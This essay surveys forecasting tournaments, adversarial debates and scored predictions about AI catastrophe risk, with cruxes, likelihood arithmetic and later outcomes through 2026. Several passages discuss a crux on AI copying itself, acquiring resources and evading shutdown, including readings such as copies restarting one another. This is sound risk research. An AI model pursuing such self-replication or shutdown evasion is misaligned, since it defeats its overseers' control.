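Researchers' opinions are still evidence about the danger. Suppose a listener thinks there would be a 60% chance of finding nearly all researchers calm if AI posed no danger of catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it did. The chance of finding them divided instead is then 40% without the danger and 80% with it, a likelihood ratio of 2, so finding them divided raises a 2% estimate of the danger to about 4%. Anyone who would have found a calm consensus reassuring should be at least slightly more worried to learn that there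 isn't one.

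## Tournaments and structured debates between the two sides

Most surveys record what people think before an opponent has challenged them. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid people who disagreed about AI risk to argue with each other for weeks or months. Hardly anyone's views changed much, but participants said what evidence would change their minds.

### The 2022 tournament

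The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease up to 2100, along with dozens of nearer-term events.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next they worked in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's summary of its reasons and could revise its forecasts again. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

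Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction after it happened, so the institute also used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for accurately predicting what other participants will forecast. A forecaster who has to guess a group's median answer without consulting its members does best by weighing the evidence well, provided the group will do the same.

However, this method rewards people for predicting the group's answer rather than reporting their own view. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects a group median of 1% should answer 1% to score well, so organisers have to ask for personal beliefs separately. The method also rewards people for sharing the group's mistakes. A physicist in 1933 who had to predict what colleagues thought of atomic power would have scored well by agreeing with Rutherford, who wrongly dismissed it.

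*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted others' estimates gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This seems to favour the sceptics, but it could also be because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so those whose own views are near the middle predict the middle well. Most estimates of extinction were low and a minority were very high, so the middle estimate was near the low end. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

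### What the two groups forecast

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the tournament's median forecasts for AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Dividing the second row by the first suggests that the experts expected roughly 25% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters roughly 18%. These figures are rough because they come from dividing medians. The groups therefore disagreed much less about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction than about whether AI would cause one.

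Much of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters may have had nothing to do with AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, and the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed about 45 nearer-term indicators. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030 and the superforecasters expected it by 2035, a small difference compared with their eightfold gap on extinction.

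Participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. Some blamed the format. One commented on the announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, when they no longer remembered their reasoning well. Another thought that strong team identities encouraged stubbornness.

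The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so to arguments about the end of the world. The 3% figure comes from AI experts who were willing to join such a tournament, so it may not reflect what AI experts in general think.

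### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, which involved fewer people and more contact between the two sides. In this method, opponents show that they can state each other's position fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and the rest came from a wider search.

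Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The two sides argued on a private forum, and participants had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The sceptics also read the main arguments for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

The central question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count.

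| Chance by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Lohn reinterpreted the gap between these two groups using Belief and Plausibility. The medians don't show how close the two groups' estimates came. The most worried sceptic ended at 2%, and the least worried member of the other group at 2.4%. Among the sceptics, estimates differed by a factor of 20,000.

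Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people would survive.

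One sceptic saw about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and expected any change to be upward. A forecaster who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now, so on that logic alone the sceptic multiplied the estimate by ten.

### How much a crux can settle

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

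U stands for the catastrophe, and C stands for a "yes" answer to the crux. Each participant estimated how likely C was and how likely U would be if C happened. The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to flawed arguments then gives the chance of U if C does not happen.

Suppose Alice thinks the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she will raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 28% if that happens. She must then lower her estimate to 15.7% if it doesn't.

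Rosenberg and colleagues measure how useful a crux is by how much its answer would improve the forecaster's expected logarithmic score on U. They call this the value of information:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). For Alice, with natural logarithms, this is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0062, or about 0.010. An oracle who told her outright whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.50 on the same scale, so the crux gives her 2% of what the oracle would. That was typical of the questions the concerned group found most useful.

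The table shows some of the cruxes. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows do not fit the formula exactly.

| By 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
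| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The question about copying and shutdown reduced the expected gap between the two sides the most. For a typical pair of opponents, one at 22.9% and the other at 0.2%, the gap would grow from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points if evaluators found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if they did not. If the pair's combined chance of a "yes" is 22%, the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, which is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic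 scale, put the reduction at about 5%.

This crux would narrow the disagreement mainly because several more years without dangerous abilities would reassure the worried side. If the abilities did appear, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

Some answers to other questions would push the sides further apart. If the named alignment researchers have not halved their estimates by 2030, the concerned group will worry more and most sceptics will not change their views. Participants also disagreed about very fast economic growth. Ten thought that a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely. Such growth might show that people can control powerful AI, or that the AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

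These conditional forecasts are fragile. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first, their median estimate of the risk if both happened was 37%, compared with 17% when they spent an hour on it. People also predicted their own reactions badly. Concerned participants often said particular policies would hardly affect their risk estimates, yet several lowered their estimates within weeks because of political attention to AI.

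### Two outlooks

The two sides tended to reason differently when making their forecasts. A typical sceptic listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, such as people building superintelligence, failing to control it, and the AI then wanting to kill everyone and succeeding. If four such steps each have a 30% chance, the chance of extinction is less than 1%. A typical concerned participant instead listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With three conditions at 80% each, the chance of survival is 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of disaster.

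Both calculations are valid if the steps are complete and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. But one person could easily find both lists reasonable and get 1% from one and 49% from the other. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of list, which reflects what the forecaster expects to happen if nobody does anything special.

The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this difference followed from the positions each side was defending. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before, but anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will come. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to convince people with good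 forecasting records is a very bad sign. The strength of that reply depends on those records, which mostly cover questions that resolve within two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on the tournament's early questions.

The groups also expected change at very different speeds. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (a 90% chance according to the sceptics and 88% according to the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays while businesses and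 governments adapt.

The two sides' forecasts look much more alike over a thousand-year horizon. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
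| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picked this out as the idea of the week. It changes what "sceptic" means, because these people expect AI to be dangerous, but later, with more time for humanity to prepare. The wider definition also narrows the gap between the two sides. Their forecasts for the period before 2100 differ less than fivefold under the wider definition, compared with more than a hundredfold for existential catastrophe. A forecast for the year 3023 is hardly evidence of what will happen by then, but it shows that the sceptics thought the danger was real.

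The sceptics also did not think the risk was negligible this century. One called 1% "a high risk", and another thought the right policy would be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Even the sceptics' final median of 0.12%, about 1 in 830, is ten times the threshold at which the safety measure in the earlier example became worth its cost.

### Why the debate stalled

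A common explanation for the tournament's results was that participants lacked technical depth. Scott Alexander suspected that many had barely met the arguments for AI risk, and that some of the "AI experts" might work in unrelated areas, such as building robot arms. The 2023 project gave the sceptics far more time and better teachers, but it ended with nearly the same gap between the two sides. Both sides could also list most of each other's best arguments. This is good evidence that ignorance alone doesn't explain the disagreement, although listing three arguments is an easy test. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the claim the concerned group put first, that survival requires many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side still misunderstood them.

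Weak incentives are harder to rule out. No payment could depend on what happens by 2100, and the 2023 participants earned an hourly rate. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This would be expected if people are less careful when nobody will check their forecasts. However, people who sincerely thought the danger was a few decades away would show the same pattern.

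The remaining explanations for the disagreement, different priors and evidence that cannot yet discriminate between the two views, are connected. People with very different priors will still converge if they keep seeing evidence that is much more likely under one view than the other. To move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The discovery that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would multiply the median sceptic's odds by only about ten. Two independent surprises of that size would move someone from 0.1% to about 9%, but nobody asked the participants how they would react to several surprises at once. Since both sides expected much the same from AI in the near term, most of what they saw in 2023 could not favour either view.

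This account fits the results best, though it doesn't explain where the different priors came from. Each group said the most informative thing it could learn by 2030 was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants meant that their peers would do so only in response to something important. But the median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds, so the two sides disagreed both about AI and about whose judgement counts as evidence.

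Forecasts may be unable to resolve some of the dispute. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. An event in 2030 can settle a factual premise and may help with a causal one, but it cannot settle whether a future in which AI rules a contented humanity would be a disaster.

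### Checking the cruxes against events

A list of cruxes is still useful to people outside the debate. It records in advance what each side expects and how each promises to react, so neither can later claim to have foreseen everything. It also gives outsiders specific events to watch for, so they don't have to rely on a general impression that AI news is frightening or dull.

One crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any problem still open from David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize Problems. By late 2026 it seemed to have resolved, though under the 2023 rules a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy still had to decide whether AI supplied the key pieces. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding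 AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

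The sceptics had given a "yes" a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Both groups thought it unlikely, but the sceptics will have come closer if the panel credits Claude with the key pieces. By the 2023 participants' own figures, a "yes" should hardly affect the dispute. The sceptics' median risk was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not, while the concerned group's was slightly lower if AI solved one. Patel took AI's progress in mathematics as a reason to expect superintelligence sooner, which is a claim about timing rather than danger.

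Most of the other questions run until 2030. The one about alignment researchers names Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, and requires three of them to halve their estimates. Christiano and Soares have continued to warn of disaster. Unless one of them changes his mind, all three of the others would have to become much less worried.

The strongest crux may be the hardest to judge. It requires METR or a similar group to conclude that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong could not tell what evading deactivation meant. It could mean only that copies of a system restart one another when someone switches one off, or that the AI breaks into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder. Anyone who plans to change their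 mind based on this crux should decide beforehand which meaning counts.

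## Past AI forecasts scored against what happened

Most of the cruxes from the 2023 debate will not be resolved until 2030, but 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had been resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the participants on them, so a listener can check whether superforecasters or domain experts predicted the next three years more accurately, and whether the most accurate participants were also the most worried.

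### The tournament's first results

AI progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
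| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four, so a fair likelihood ratio is probably closer to the ratio for a single outcome, which is between 2 and 4.

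Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

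Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the third percentile among participants.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The questions favoured these rules, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the olympiad, however, predicting no change would have failed completely. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the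 trend rule. For the next few years, a listener should prefer a group's median to one expert's view, and should expect a good reason from anyone whose forecast departs from the trend.

Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-range risk, including extinction. This was a weak test, because a true correlation of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from zero with at most 169 participants, and 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly. Still, a strong connection would probably have been visible, so neither side can cite the results as proof that its members are the better forecasters.

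### A survey about 2025

A second record comes from people who were much more worried than the average tournament participant. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted AI progress over the coming year. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If worried people generally exaggerate what AI can do, their forecasts should have been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

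| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
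| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but some respondents had already seen half of the year's progress on FrontierMath when they answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the score from 2% to 24%.

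The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since true revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew 4.8-fold, so even someone who knew the true starting figure and expected it to triple would have predicted too little, at $19.2 billion.

Respondents who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups could be similarly accurate because people can expect the same test scores but disagree about whether the tests measure progress towards AGI.

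One group of survey questions was more relevant to the dispute about danger, asking whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how much its own models could help with dangerous activities. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would go from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Even this worried group underestimated the chance of a rise. But the rating describes what a model could help someone do, so it can rise without anyone being hurt.

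### Todd's comparison

The most detailed comparison of different kinds of forecaster is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It compares forecasts with about 18 months of results, up to October 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

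| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most panellists: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
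| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | "AI 2027": $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were already higher than those of most experts and superforecasters. Todd blames two mistakes. Many of the forecasts assumed a rate of progress between the previous year's fast trend and the older, slower one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the fast trend would continue. Todd also read test scores too literally. When scores rise along a curve that starts slowly, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

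The comparison depends on who chose the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the formal questions for its monthly expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd then chose which of them to discuss and added informal predictions from a March 2025 article that argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd therefore made some of the forecasts, helped select which ones to score, and scored them. Admitting to large errors makes the account more credible, but these errors also support Todd's view that AI is advancing fast. A different selection might look less one-sided. The tournament's four AI outcomes are better evidence because the organisers fixed those questions in 2022, and there too forecasters tended to expect slower progress than occurred.

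"AI 2027" is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group averaged over categories because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all the predictions would have given 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By October 2026 Todd put the pace at 70–90% and called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, although its critics had treated it as extreme.

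### Forecasts that were too fast

In other records, forecasters who expected fast progress did much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions. Five had settled by September 2026, and only one of those, the olympiad gold medal, came true on time. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's about computer code.

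Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* puts the actual share at about 40% of code, and 20–25% of the code that went into finished products. The worried group's forecast for SWE-bench was also too high. So was the one in "AI 2027", which predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 will probably prove too high too.

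The ledger's results and Todd's conflict less than they seem to. The ledger covers the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and counts one that comes true six months late as a failure. Todd measures how late the predictions were, and finds that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Someone deciding in 2016 whether to stop training radiologists needed the ledger's test, but a one-year delay matters much less to a government that needs several years to write and enforce a law.

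Todd and most of the panel correctly expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now. Todd had written that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". This small effect is compatible with the revenue surprise, because even $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of the money comes from abroad. People who expected AI to do well on tests but change the economy slowly therefore have the best record so far, at least on these questions. The results give little support to the view that AI would stop improving.

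### A famous problem solved 28 years early

The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, though formal validation could take several years. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude followed in November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct.

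A median date of 2054 still left some chance of an early solution. If the yearly chance is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 30 years, the chance of a solution within two years is 1 − 0.5^(2/30), or about 4.5% (1 in 22). The early result is therefore strong evidence against a forecast with that median and steady odds, but weaker evidence than the 28-year gap makes it seem.

Professional forecasters did no better with much more recent information. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that, in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to foresee it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, who tells readers not to worry about extinction, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

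That counts against Marcus's judgement of what AI can do, but not against everyone who doubts the danger, because the sceptics in the 2023 debate had thought such a solution twice as likely as the worried side did.

### Why speed does not settle danger

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction as a guide to policy, but they accept that skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence about future milestones. They also warn that the meaning of a forecast depends on how the milestone is defined. In 2024, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% probability that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science.

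An estimate of the risk depends on at least two things: how soon powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to do great harm once it does. Nearly all the scored forecasts are about timing, but they should still affect a listener's overall estimate. The expert panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance would put the overall risk at 4.4% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%). If they raised that chance to 60% because of the record of underestimates, their estimate would rise to 6.8%. That is a meaningful increase, but the much larger disagreement about how likely powerful AI is to do great harm would be unchanged.

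The errors in this record also mostly reflect a single surprise, the speed of AI progress. Alexander reports that some specialists see no flaw in the usual forecasting methods. They argue that forecasters who say 95% should be wrong one time in twenty, and that a single misjudgement of AI's speed would produce dozens of errors together. Others suspect the methods, because good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, while the people who did best on AI trusted a big idea, that more computing power reliably produces more capable models. If the errors were bad luck, forecasts of AI should be about right from now on, but if the methods are at fault, forecasts will keep underestimating the speed of progress.

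### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that even a long record of forecasts could not show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% even to an event with a true chance of one in a million.

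Under the Brier score, G's average extra penalty is (0.01 − q)² when the true probability q is below 0.01, and zero otherwise. For q between 0 and 0.01, that penalty averages 0.01²/3, or about 0.000033. Only one event in a hundred is in that range, so G's average disadvantage across all events is about 0.00000033.

Luck has a far larger effect than G's disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so a score typically differs from its average by about 0.3. Over N forecasts, the effect of luck on the average score shrinks to 0.3/√N, which is as small as G's disadvantage only when N is around a trillion. The logarithmic score penalizes G more, by about 0.000025 per event, which lowers the required N to the order of a hundred million. A forecaster who answered one question a minute without stopping would need about 190 years to make that many forecasts.

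The numbers are this large only if F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, luck affects them equally wherever they agree, so only the questions with a true probability below 1% matter. About a thousand of those would usually be enough to show that F is better. If probabilities are spread evenly, that takes about 100,000 questions in total, a thousandth of the lower figure. The difference between F and G is therefore detectable in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

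Skill at forecasting unlikely AI disasters is undetectable in practice, because nobody has a thousand settled questions about them. An organiser could test forecasters on other rare events, such as bank failures or dam collapses, but skill at predicting those might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages forecasters to exaggerate. The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events far more than overestimates, so a forecaster who has only a vague range in mind will lean towards its upper end. But as they concede in a note, forecasters can expect to score best by reporting the average of their range. That average is also the right number for deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile, so a forecaster who reports it is not exaggerating.

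None of this favours reassurance over warning. Neither a superforecaster's record on ordinary questions nor an AI expert's record can show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI could help with a shortage of forecasts. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. Such systems are mostly ordinary language models with extra software that makes them search for evidence, split a question into parts and combine several answers.

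In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best AI model on ForecastBench, which tests predictions about real future events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up with the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cowen, who wants to press ahead with AI, had predicted the pace of its progress much more accurately than Silver.

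Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts get older, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

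An AI can also score well by copying market prices. On many of the questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the test, most of them AI systems, and found none that reliably beat the price it was shown. The best AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, "parity" may therefore mean mainly that both roughly match the market.

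Live competitions avoid the problem of old human data. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In September 2026, however, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup. One person built the winner in under 150 hours. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, since the strongest humans may not have entered. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with top forecasters, but now thinks they are close. The evidence supports rough equality between AI systems and top human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months.

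Performance also varies with the subject. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave language models recent news about the events they were forecasting. The news made the models more accurate on some kinds of question and less accurate on others, where they put too much weight on rumours and the latest headlines, or stopped following the question's definitions.

### Conditional and long-range questions

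A government considering a pause in AI development needs a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of a catastrophe with and without the pause. When the institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists told Alexander that the systems were gradually improving but were probably still behind the best superforecasters.

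Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a frightening AI accident. Governments would pause development with 90% probability after an accident and 10% otherwise. A pause always halves the risk of catastrophe, from 10% to 5% after an accident and from 2% to 1% without one. The chance of catastrophe given a pause is then:

(0.18 × 5% + 0.08 × 1%)/0.26 = 3.8%

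The chance given no pause is:

(0.02 × 10% + 0.72 × 2%)/0.74 = 2.2%

The pause looks harmful because governments mostly pause when the danger is already high. To measure its effect, a forecaster has to compare worlds that are alike except for the pause. Ten yes-or-no factors to hold constant produce 1,024 combinations, which are far too many for a human team, but an AI could work through them given enough money. Nobody can check the answers directly, because history can't be rerun. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed. Success there would be encouraging, though a game has fixed rules that its designers fully know.

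These systems are particularly weak at forecasting AI progress, as the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem shows. Alexander asked whether a user could get round this by telling the system to assume that powerful AI will arrive soon. The institute's staff replied that the system then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

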